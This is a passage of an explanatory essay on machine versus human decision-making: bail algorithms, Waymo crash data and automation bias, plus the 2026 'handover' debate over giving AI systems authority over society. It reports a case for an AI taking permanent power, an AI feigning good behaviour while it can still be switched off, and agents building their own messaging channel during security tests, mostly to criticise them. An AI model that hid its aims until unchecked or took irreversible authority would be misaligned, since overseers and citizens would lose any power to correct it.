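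He compares the digital system with existing "human 'algorithms'", the habits by which officials and judges reach decisions. The comparison may be fairly literal in some courts. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, trained models on misdemeanour bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, and found that small formulas could capture most judges' decisions. A defendant who insists on a human judge there may get something close to an untested formula. Judgment may matter most in the cases the formulas don't explain, and Manchanda and colleagues suggest concentrating attention on those.

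Coglianese also doubts that people always want a human to decide. He points out that eBay settles disputes between buyers and sellers with an automated tool, and customers who have used it are more likely to come back than those who never had a dispute. This is weak evidence about what disability claimants want, because a buyer who dislikes eBay can shop elsewhere. His stronger example is that some claimants now wait years for an official's decision, and many of them might prefer a machine's answer this week.

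A right to a better decision would be hard for one person to enforce. A claimant can find out whether an official decided her claim, but she can't tell whether another method would have made fewer mistakes, because only the office has those figures. In practice, the right would probably work as a duty on the government to measure and publish its errors.

### Formulas against experts

Evidence that formulas can outperform people is much older than modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of using facts about people to make predictions about them: a clinician's judgment and a fixed formula. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, later drew on 136 studies and concluded that the formula was almost always as good or better.

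The formulas' advantage was often modest. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, put it at about 10% on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were much more accurate in 33% to 47% of studies, and clinicians in 6% to 16%. Experienced clinicians did no better against the formulas than beginners. Clinicians also did worse relative to the formulas when the information included an interview, which counts against the view that an official would judge the woman better after meeting her.

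These studies compared ways of combining facts that somebody had already collected. An official who telephones the woman can learn that her physiotherapist has notes, which a formula working from the file could not discover.

### The bail study and its missing outcomes

The best-known comparison in law concerns bail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on New York City cases to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court if released. In their simulations, letting the model choose whom to jail reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear.

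When a judge jails a defendant, nobody finds out whether he would have come to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It matters because judges see things that are missing from the records. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) gives remorse and a gang tattoo as examples. Suppose a judge jails a man with a clean record because he has said in the courtroom that he will leave the state. A model given only the record would release him, and researchers simulating its decisions might assume that he would behave like other men with clean records.

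Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges who see similar defendants but differ in strictness. If a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80, the researchers let the model pick ten more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90. They know how all 90 behaved, so they can compare the model's remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80 without guessing.

This method can only test the effect of jailing more people. When the model would release someone whom the judges jailed, researchers have to estimate what that person would have done. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method of making this estimate depends on assumptions that nobody can verify. The bail study is therefore good evidence that judges rank defendants badly, but weaker evidence for the exact size of the gains.

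Randomised trials avoid much of the guesswork in comparing judges with algorithms, and one in Dane County, Wisconsin, favoured the judge. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) gave a judge a risk score in randomly chosen cases. No court let the score decide alone, but the random design allowed the researchers to calculate limits on how well it would have done. It would have misclassified more arrestees than the judge did, mainly by recommending cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble. In cases where the judge did not see the score, it recommended cash bail about 37% of the time, while the judge imposed bail about 25% of the time. A less strict cutoff might have done better. A large language model also did worse than the judge, but it dated from 2024 or earlier, and current models are far more capable.

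Results from other comparisons also differ. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe them as mixed, and find that most tools in use rely on old statistical methods. They report that six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020), algorithms predicted reoffending better than lay people did in three of four datasets, and about equally well in the fourth. But these people were not judges, and they had only a written summary of each case.

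*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the problem of missing outcomes extends well beyond bail, because many decisions to admit or exclude people also hide what would have happened otherwise. If the benefits office pays the woman, it will never learn whether she could have held a job without the money. To replace the invented 12% and 7% with real figures, the office would have to ask experienced people to carefully decide a sample of claims again. Its measure of the machine's accuracy would then depend on human judgment.

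### Driverless cars

Driving suits the outcome-based view better. Nearly everyone agrees that fewer injuries are better, and crashes can be observed whether a person or a machine is driving. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes causing injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, with about three instead of the expected 58. These figures include crashes regardless of fault.

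These figures come from the company, but they are based on crash reports it must file with the federal government, and anyone can download the data. The insurers' research institute, IIHS, has also done its own analysis. According to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The reduction was smaller in San Francisco, at 35%. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

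The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in those areas, including people who are drunk, tired or in old cars. The cars' age seems to explain little of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for drivers overall and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars. A similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers isn't possible yet because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A careful driver therefore can't conclude that a Waymo is five times safer than she is.

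Some of the gap in injuries also arises because many driverless cars are empty when they crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody in it. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, compared with 66% of the human ones. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raises the 28% to 44%, so the empty cars explain about 42% of the difference. They affect how often a crash injures someone, but don't explain why Waymo has fewer crashes.

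Waymo's comparison covers ordinary streets but not freeways, and it doesn't adjust for the time of day. It doesn't cover snow, because the cities get hardly any, or other companies, because only Waymo publishes its mileage. Within these limits, the evidence is strong, and it seriously challenges the view that people should keep driving for the sake of their autonomy. Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, who had no say in who was driving.

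### When nobody agrees what counts as correct

Calling one decision-maker more accurate assumes an agreed target, and many decisions don't have one. Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, imagines a health authority that finds rotten fruit in a shop. The law lets it close the shop, fine the owner or publish the matter in the local newspaper. An official has to decide what counts as rotten and which response best serves the law's purpose. A system trained on past cases could learn what officials usually did, but matching their decisions wouldn't show that they chose well.

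Even a good prediction leaves part of the decision open. A tool may correctly estimate that a defendant has a 35% chance of reoffending, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that whether 35% is high enough to jail him is a question about values. Training can also confuse facts with values. *Judging facts, judging norms* found that people label the same thing differently when asked to describe it than when asked whether it breaks a rule. Models trained on the factual labels then make different judgments from models trained on the labels about rule-breaking.

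This reply is persuasive where the law asks whether one could "reasonably expect" the woman to work. It has little force against a self-driving car that hits fewer pedestrians. It also doesn't show that officials decide the disputed cases better, because without a correct answer to aim for, they can't be more accurate either. Since accuracy can't settle those cases, answerability and role-reversibility can count for more without making any decision less accurate. Covilla would still allow machines some discretionary work, such as using past patterns to choose which fruit sellers to inspect.

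### One system, one mistake

Different officials make different mistakes. If one thinks that anyone who can walk to the shops can work, a colleague who hears the woman's appeal may disagree. A system that makes this mistake will make it about everyone like her, in every office that uses it. If all the offices in a country use the same system, she can't avoid the mistake by moving.

Waymo's cars shared a fault of this kind. They would slow down or stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drive past it while children were getting on or off. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations. Waymo updated the software in November 2025, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. A year later, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles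 Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that the federal road-safety regulator was investigating whether the fix had failed, because most of the violations had happened after it.

A shared fault also has an advantage, since a company can correct it in every car at once. Waymo's recall covered 3,067 cars, and no one could correct that many human drivers overnight. But the correction has to work, and somebody has to notice if it doesn't. Involving people may not fix the problem either. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal investigators, describes a Waymo that stopped for a school bus in January and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car passed the bus, as did five other vehicles.

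The worry about repeated mistakes is strongest when the mistakes affect the same people each time or are hard to detect. It isn't a reason to ignore the totals, because Waymo's crash figures already include any crashes caused by a shared fault. The worry also depends on how accurate the system is.

### Choosing a worse outcome

Adults who understand their situation can refuse medical treatment, even if they will probably die without it. In 1993 an English court upheld the right of a man with schizophrenia to refuse the amputation of his gangrenous foot. The court asked whether he understood the choice and let him decide whether to take the risk. A machine that predicted survival perfectly would have given him better information, but surgeons would still have needed his consent.

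This is the strongest reply when the decision is about a person's own body or life, such as whether the woman should retrain as a bookkeeper. She might rather choose her course badly than have a system choose it well, and she is the one who would spend two years on it.

The reply doesn't apply to her benefit claim, because that decision was never hers to make. By opting out of the automated system, she can accept a higher risk of error for herself but not for the next claimant. A society might vote to keep officials making these decisions and accept the extra mistakes, much as the town council kept its bus to the cemetery. But most voters would never claim disability benefit, so they would mainly be accepting the mistakes on behalf of the people who do.

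Driving falls between the two. Someone who loves driving may reasonably accept more danger to herself. At the rates Waymo reports, if she drove 10,000 miles a year on those streets and crashed as often as the average driver, her yearly chance of being in a crash that injures someone would be about three percentage points higher than if Waymo drove her. She can accept the risk to herself, but a cyclist on the same street has not agreed to the added risk.

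## Whether societies should hand power to machines

The cyclist can still vote for a government that will restrict driverless cars, or one that will require them, and vote it out if she dislikes the result. The arguments so far have assumed that people keep this power, so that if one legislature automates benefit claims, the next can return them to officials. But some people who build AI or write about it think that machines will, or should, take over the legislature's role too. They call this "handover", the lasting transfer of authority over a society's direction from people to AI systems.

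The town council that kept its cemetery bus had not handed over power in this sense, because the councillors still made the final decision. In a handover, the town would give the system the buses, the budget and the planning rules, along with the power to decide what they are for, and no later election could reverse this. It isn't obvious what the town would have lost if the system then governed well, with lower taxes, no potholes, and a cemetery stop kept because the system had worked out that people would miss it.

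### Knowing better and being in charge

Danaher is fairly relaxed about AI assistants in private life, but he worries more about governments. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he uses "algocracy" for government that relies on computer algorithms to organise information and to make or steer decisions. He argues that a public decision is legitimate only if the people it binds can take part in the process behind it and understand its grounds. The more a government relies on algorithms that nobody can follow, the less its citizens can do either, so it may lose legitimacy even as its decisions improve. Danaher sees no easy solution, because refusing to use the algorithms would be a moral loss if they make better decisions, and he doubts that human reviewers or explanations can keep the systems comprehensible for long.

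Citizens already understand little of what governments do. Few could explain how a central bank sets interest rates, but some people can, including the bank's critics, and a parliament that listens to them can change the bank's instructions. In the town, perhaps nobody could explain why the system had moved the library, and nobody could order the system to move it back.

Even if the system explained every decision clearly and was always right, the philosopher David Estlund would still ask what entitled it to give orders. A doctor may know better than her patient that he should stop drinking, but that doesn't give her the authority to make him stop. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and answers the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He was arguing against epistocracy, or rule by those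 who know most. He thinks political authority needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are.

That last step may be weaker against machines than against professors. If a system had correctly forecast every recession for thirty years, few reasonable people could deny its expertise on recessions. They could still disagree about whether avoiding one was worth higher prices, and its forecasting record couldn't settle that question. Estlund also can't treat the quality of decisions as irrelevant, since he thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to do better than choosing laws at random.

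Philip Pettit's objection applies even where there is no disagreement. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as non-domination, which means that people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere in their lives without having to answer to them, even if that person never uses it. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all day, but only because the master allows it. The townspeople would be in the same position, since they would have their cemetery bus only as long as the system allowed it.

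Domination is bad for slaves partly because they have to flatter their master and watch his moods. An AI ruler might have no moods and no use for flattery, so the townspeople could live without fear. Pettit would say they were still unfree, but someone who values freedom mainly because of what domination does to people might disagree. It also matters whether the system is an agent, because on Pettit's account only agents can dominate people. A drought can ruin a farmer without dominating her. If the system is only a mechanism, the people who configured it may dominate the town instead, which would be about as bad.

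### The case for handover

The best-known defence of handover is *Against Against Handover*, which the essayist Scott Alexander published in October 2026. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the debate, Alexander distinguishes handoverism from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at humanity's expense. Handoverists put human interests first, but think that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve those interests best. (An aligned AI is one that reliably pursues the goals and values its makers meant it to have.)

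Alexander treats government as a service that machines might take over if they provided it better. People don't generally think less of a town for hiring a company to collect its rubbish. On this view, if an AI could keep the peace and run the courts better than any minister, insisting on ministers would mean accepting more crime and more wrongful convictions to have a person in the job.

Alexander sets out five versions, which Parekh lists as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. In political theory, a night-watchman state does little more than protect people from force and fraud, so that version would presumably leave people to run most of their own affairs. Under the God version, people would control only what the AI chose to leave to them. If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, Alexander writes, "I'd rather let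 it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes and criticises this passage.

The comparison with rubbish collection fits some parts of government better than others. A town can check whether someone has emptied the bins. The decision to run a bus to the cemetery depends on what kind of town residents want, and a service provider normally leaves such decisions to the customer. In the "God" version, the provider would make those decisions as well.

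Many people who support handing power to machines are more resigned to it than enthusiastic. Teslo, a writer who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, describes an employee of a large AI company who said it was not his preferred outcome. He thought it was better than everyone dying, and once superintelligence existed he could not "see any other option for where humanity will go". She estimates, from conversations rather than a survey, that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of this view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. Dean Ball, who leads a team at OpenAI that studies the long-term future, has a similar impression and calls the view a "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said in a lecture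 at Harvard that people share a feeling that it is inevitable rather than a belief that it is good.

### The Axios story and Amodei's reply

The argument reached a wider public on 25 November 2026, when Axios published *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026). According to the story, it was common at Anthropic to think that people should give up some of their decisions to superintelligent AI. Its claims had different sources:

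| Claim | Who held it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems | Some Anthropic employees | Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions |
| People should turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Interview with the *New York Times*, February 2026 |
| Democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if adversaries deploy them first | Amodei | CBS interview, February 2026 |
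| AI systems might distribute an economy's resources | Amodei, as one possible future | His essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2024 |
| A better world would be a "utopia ruled by god in a box" | An Anthropic slide several years old | Documents from a lawsuit |

On the other side, Mills also reported that Amodei had said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions, and that an AI's way of distributing resources could derive from human values. A spokesperson said that Amodei had often advocated human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Critics warned that giving up some decisions would put people on a slippery slope to forfeiting free will.

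Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as saying that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" to become more efficient or more secure. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it made decisions more efficiently. He also said the Axios story had confused letting AI govern a society with letting it complete a whole task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Even with tasks, he thought companies might sometimes have to slow down or stop, for example if AI built its own successors without adequate human supervision. Axios stood by its report.

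The story and the denial can both be true, because Amodei denied wanting machines to govern, and most of the remarks Mills attributed to him were about particular kinds of decision. His distinction is easy to apply to driving but harder to apply to an AI that distributes a country's income, because settling who gets what is a large part of governing. He might answer that he was describing a possibility, not recommending it, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

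Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other leaders of Anthropic have been much more explicit. One of them may be the co-founder Tom Brown, whom Parekh, citing a 2025 interview, lists as expecting a "handoff". That is better evidence of opinion inside the company than of Amodei's own view. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who himself opposes handover, defends Amodei in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026). He finds the denial consistent with everything else he knows Amodei has said in public, calls the story's framing uncharitable at best, and doubts that the 2023 slide went through full corporate approval.

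Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that nobody voted for companies to build machines that can replace people, and that trying to build them is incompatible with a truly democratic approach to AI. If he is right, his objection applies equally to the rivals who criticised Anthropic.

Those rivals compete with Anthropic for customers, staff and investors. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, less than a week before the story. Among the critics, Alexandr Wang leads AI at Meta and Sam Altman runs OpenAI. Ball also works for OpenAI, but says in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay adapted from his lecture, that his views are his own. Amodei accused unnamed competitors of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for talking about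 human control while selling products that automate just as much. He also has a company to protect, at a time when many voters dislike AI.

The executives now all publicly oppose handing society over to AI. Wang wrote that people should not accept a handover, Altman called it a "terrible idea", and Amodei rejected it just as firmly. However, they do disagree with people such as Alexander, and there is real doubt about whether anyone has a workable way to avoid a handover.

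### Whether self-rule is worth its price

*Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) says that no amount of scientific discovery or economic growth would be worth the long-run loss of individual autonomy. Amodei's "never" sounds just as absolute. About 60 million people die each year, many of them from diseases that a much better-run world might prevent or cure. If giving up elections would reliably save six million of them a year, it would be hard to tell those people that self-determination mattered more, particularly those who live under dictators and have no elections.

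Voters acting together can remove a government, and under handover they couldn't. On Pettit's view, that shared power is what keeps a government from being a master. A defender of handover might object that one vote among forty million almost never changes the result, so the average citizen would hardly notice losing it. This is true of each vote taken separately, but the power to remove a government comes from all the votes together.

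An absolute ban on trading self-rule for safety also doesn't match how free societies have behaved. The Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies, and democracies have postponed elections during wars. But Roman dictators were supposed to serve for no more than six months, and a postponed election still has to be held. These precedents suggest that the need to survive can outweigh the value of self-rule for a while, and they offer little support for giving up self-rule permanently.

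To save the six million, a society needs the AI's knowledge of medicine, engineering and administration, but it could follow the AI's advice while keeping the power to ignore it. Handing over power would add only the benefit of stopping people from ignoring good advice. That benefit might still be large, since people have often ignored good advice about vaccines, for example. But it's smaller than the total good the AI could do, which is what supporters of a handover tend to count.

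### Consent to something nobody can undo

Teslo does not see what part the consent of most of humanity would play in a handover of power to machines, or what democracy would mean afterwards. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) refuses in advance, writing, "I do not consent."

A handover would need the public's consent, and the usual way to get it is a vote. If 70% of a country voted to hand power to machines, the other 30% would lose their share in governing themselves because the majority had given up its own. Majorities often overrule minorities, but the losers can normally try again at the next election, and after a handover there would not be one. Even a unanimous vote would leave out people not yet born. In *Rights of Man* (1791), Thomas Paine denied that any generation could bind all later ones, and he was objecting to a lesser commitment, a parliament's promise of obedience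 to a line of kings.

Permanently handing power to machines would take away later generations' power to choose what their society does. Other irreversible choices, such as draining a marsh or letting a language die, remove particular options but leave that power intact. Every generation makes some choices of this kind for its descendants, so irreversibility alone can't be the objection to a handover. Mill argued that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery, and his argument applies with more force here because each voter would also be giving up other people's freedom.

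A society could try to make the transfer reversible by having the AI promise to return power whenever people ask. How well this works depends on whether people could take power back if the AI refused. If they could, because they still controlled the switches and knew how to run the country, they would have delegated government rather than handed it over. If they had to rely on the AI to keep its promise, they would be like a slave whose master has promised to free him on request. The slave may be right to trust his master, but his freedom still depends on the master's decision.

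### Checking a ruler in advance

Alexander supports handing over power only if people are first satisfied that the AI is fully aligned. Teslo doubts that they ever could be, and one difficulty is that tests can't rule out rare failures. If a system makes 10,000 important decisions in tests without a serious failure, its testers can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once in 3,300 decisions. (The upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of decisions tested.) A system that ran a country might make 3,300 important decisions in an hour.

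Even that limit assumes that later decisions resemble the ones in the tests. The most important difference is that people can still switch the system off during the tests. They can see how it behaves without that check only after they have given up the power to do anything about it. A system that wanted power would have a reason to behave well until then, and so would a good one, so people could not tell the two apart by their good behaviour. Researchers may one day be able to work out a system's aims from its inner workings with enough confidence to settle the matter. Until then, there is good reason for the caution about irrevocable power in Anthropic's constitution.

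Voters cannot verify what a president will do in office, any more than they could verify what an AI ruler would do. They accept this uncertainty because the president's term ends, the courts can overrule her and soldiers can refuse an illegal order. Handing power to an AI would remove these checks, so people would need to know far more about it than they have ever known about a human ruler.

This objection depends on accuracy in the broad sense, since good enough evidence would answer it. Zhou thinks such evidence can't exist, because every person, group and AI is a coalition of competing wills. An old proposal in AI safety, "coherent extrapolated volition", would have a machine do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Zhou replies that nobody has a single such will for a machine to follow, so any permanent settlement would create permanent losers, who would be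 right to resist it.

If the town is split over the cemetery bus, for example, a system "aligned with the town" must still favour one side. Human governments do this too, and Alexander could fairly say that an AI only needs to do it better. But when a human council decides, the people who wanted a bus to the swimming pool instead can stand for election next year. Zhou's argument is strongest against a ruler that nobody can replace, and much weaker against an imperfectly aligned adviser.

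### Losing control without deciding to

All this assumes that people will get to choose. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people might lose control of their societies even if no AI seizes power and nobody decides to give it away. In their view, economies, states and cultures have served human interests fairly well only because they needed people to work, fight, pay taxes and buy things. Once machines fill these roles more cheaply, that need disappears. Managers and ministers who keep people involved lose out to rivals who don't. A state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. Companies that replace their staff grow richer and can lobby for laws that make it easier to replace more workers.

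Ball makes nearly the same argument about political power. Rulers have always needed soldiers to obey them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to pay taxes. If machines can do the fighting and the administration, and data centres can supply the revenue, a government no longer has to bargain with its people. He warns that people could be losing power even while they still vote. Countries that live on oil offer an imperfect precedent. Many of their governments tax people lightly and seldom listen to them. Norway is a democratic exception, but it was a democracy long before it found oil.

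Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks gives little protection against a gradual handover of power. Designing a drug is a task, but so are drafting a budget, assessing a benefit claim and summarising the news for a minister. A society could automate each of these for good reasons, without ever voting on AI rule, and end up with ministers who approve what they can't assess. Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, describes this as people keeping formal authority while losing effective control. His example is around 1,200 OpenAI agents that built themselves a messaging system during security tests, in steps that each made sense on their own. He compares regulators who evaluate one AI model at a time to those who examined individual banks before the financial crisis and missed the danger in the system as a whole.

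The likelihood of the larger process is uncertain. It requires machines that are more competitive than people in almost every role, and most of the argument for it is theoretical. In his lecture, Ball pointed out that someone who had heard five or ten years ago what AI could do by 2026 would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there was. He took this as a sign that believers in the silent consensus overestimate how fast machines displace people. He also admitted that he could be wrong, and that if companies run entirely by AI began to outcompete human ones, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" might have to be abandoned. Employment is also a lagging indicator, because people could keep their jobs for years after their judgment had stopped making much difference to what their employers did.

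Opponents of a handover can use the argument as a reason to act while people still have bargaining power. Supporters can use it to say that if people are going to lose control anyway, they would do better to choose a benevolent AI deliberately than to drift into rule by whatever wins in the market. The supporters' conclusion follows only if the loss of control is unavoidable, and believing that it is could help make it unavoidable.

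Mowshowitz comes closest to accepting that handing power to machines is unavoidable on the present course. He opposes it, but the only alternative he considers better is not building superintelligent AI. Every other plan he knows of seems to him either worse or too unstable to last. One of these comes from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who would use AIs to monitor other AIs and keep the aligned ones ahead of the rest. Mowshowitz admires Barak's account but says it needs a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce.

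OpenAI has proposed something between Barak's plan and that one. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but insist that the company must keep building smarter AI. If such a limit held, it would answer much of Mowshowitz's objection. But a company that stopped at the limit could lose to one that didn't, which is the pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe.

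### A citizens' assembly to set the pace

Competition might be easier to restrain than this suggests. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for slower improvement in AI models, and Altman agreed within hours. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, explain why such agreement doesn't stop the race. Each company fears that its rivals will carry on, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other. They compare both races to Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt. Hunters who stay together will catch a stag and eat for days, but if one leaves to chase a hare, he gets a small meal and the others go hungry.

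Invented numbers show how this works for two companies. Each cell gives the value of the outcome to the first company:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

If the company is sure that its rival will slow down, it does best to slow down too. If p is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing down is therefore better only if p is more than two-thirds. Somebody has to convince the company that its rival is that likely to slow down, but the company will then slow down without being forced.

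Landemore and Tang think this takes verification and a witness that every side finds credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which could provide the verification. But evaluators whom the companies engage and who judge them by the companies' own thresholds won't reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

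The proposal depends on the table's value of 3 for racing while the rival slows down. If that value were 5, the company would do better to race whatever it expected the rival to do, and no witness could change that. Landemore and Tang assume that a lead would be temporary and might ruin everyone, including the leader. A company or government that expected AI to improve itself fast enough to make its lead permanent might put the value much higher than 5.

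An assembly would also partly answer the complaint that nobody voted for any of this. Its members would not own or work for the companies, and, like jurors, they would go home afterwards and live with their decision. But they would still be a few people speaking for billions who hadn't chosen them, so, like a parliament, they could not consent to an irreversible handover on everyone's behalf. Setting a speed limit would require less authority, because a later assembly could change it. If the evaluators found that a company had broken the limit, the assembly could announce it publicly, but a government would have to make the company stop.

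## Whether human reviewers change automated decisions for the better

A citizens' assembly on AI is only a proposal, but officials, judges and doctors already review machines' recommendations every day, and many laws depend on them doing it well. If the official who reviews the former warehouse worker's claim approves whatever the system recommends, she catches no mistakes, can't defend the decision to the worker, and gives the public no more say over it. Even people who want whoever decides better, human or machine, to make the decision can object, because they are paying the official only to sign it.

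### Why people accept a machine's mistakes

People with automation bias trust a machine's output too readily. They may overlook a problem because the system gave no alert, or follow its advice despite contrary evidence. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites a study of police in London who used live facial recognition. The police judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were.

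The bias comes partly from limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which traced the bias to how people divide their attention. An official with sixty files to clear by five o'clock can most easily save time on the claims that arrive with an answer attached. Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, in which participants corrected fewer of an AI system's errors when correcting them took extra work.

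Accurate systems make the problem worse. If a system is right about 98 claims in 100, an official who carefully checks 30 files will more often than not find no mistakes, and she reasonably learns that checking rarely finds any.

Fear of blame may also lead officials to defer to the system, since an official who overrules it and turns out to be wrong is solely responsible for the mistake. But the same fear can lead people to overrule it. Green reports that American judges often jail defendants whom a risk tool would release. A likely reason is that a released defendant who commits a crime makes the news, while a harmless one who stays in jail does not.

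Automation bias also varies by setting. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake or expertise in the tasks, and the evidence was much weaker among experts doing their usual work. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists saw a wrong answer from the model in 120 of 5,264 observations. Only 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer.

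### How a careful reviewer can add errors

Even a reviewer with no automation bias can make decisions worse. The benefits system imagined earlier gets 700 of 10,000 claims wrong. If an official notices and corrects half of those mistakes, she removes 350 errors. But if she also wrongly changes 5% of the 9,300 correct decisions, she adds 465 errors, and the total rises to 815. Her review would reduce the total only if she wrongly changed fewer than about 3.8% of the correct decisions.

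If a better system made only 200 mistakes, the same official would correct 100 of them and introduce 490 new ones. Reviewers therefore have to be more selective about which decisions they change as the system becomes more accurate.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that most of the evidence shows people can't carry out the oversight these policies describe.

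An office can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a token reviewer. Under policies that call for meaningful review, reviewers should be free to disagree, understand the algorithm and weigh all the other evidence. Most officials are already free to disagree, but that doesn't help if people tend to misjudge which recommendations to override, and Green finds that they usually do. Explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. A more basic problem is that governments buy these systems because they are supposed to predict better than officials, then ask the officials to check them.

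Green also argues that a promise of human oversight makes poor systems look acceptable. Detroit police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system blamed the people using it, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to have a score if it may never change a sentence.

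He would require an agency to justify any such system in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to win public approval before using it. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency. But his evidence shows that reviewers often fail, not that they must. He mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

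### Fake hotel reviews and birds

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone. But they did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant difference.

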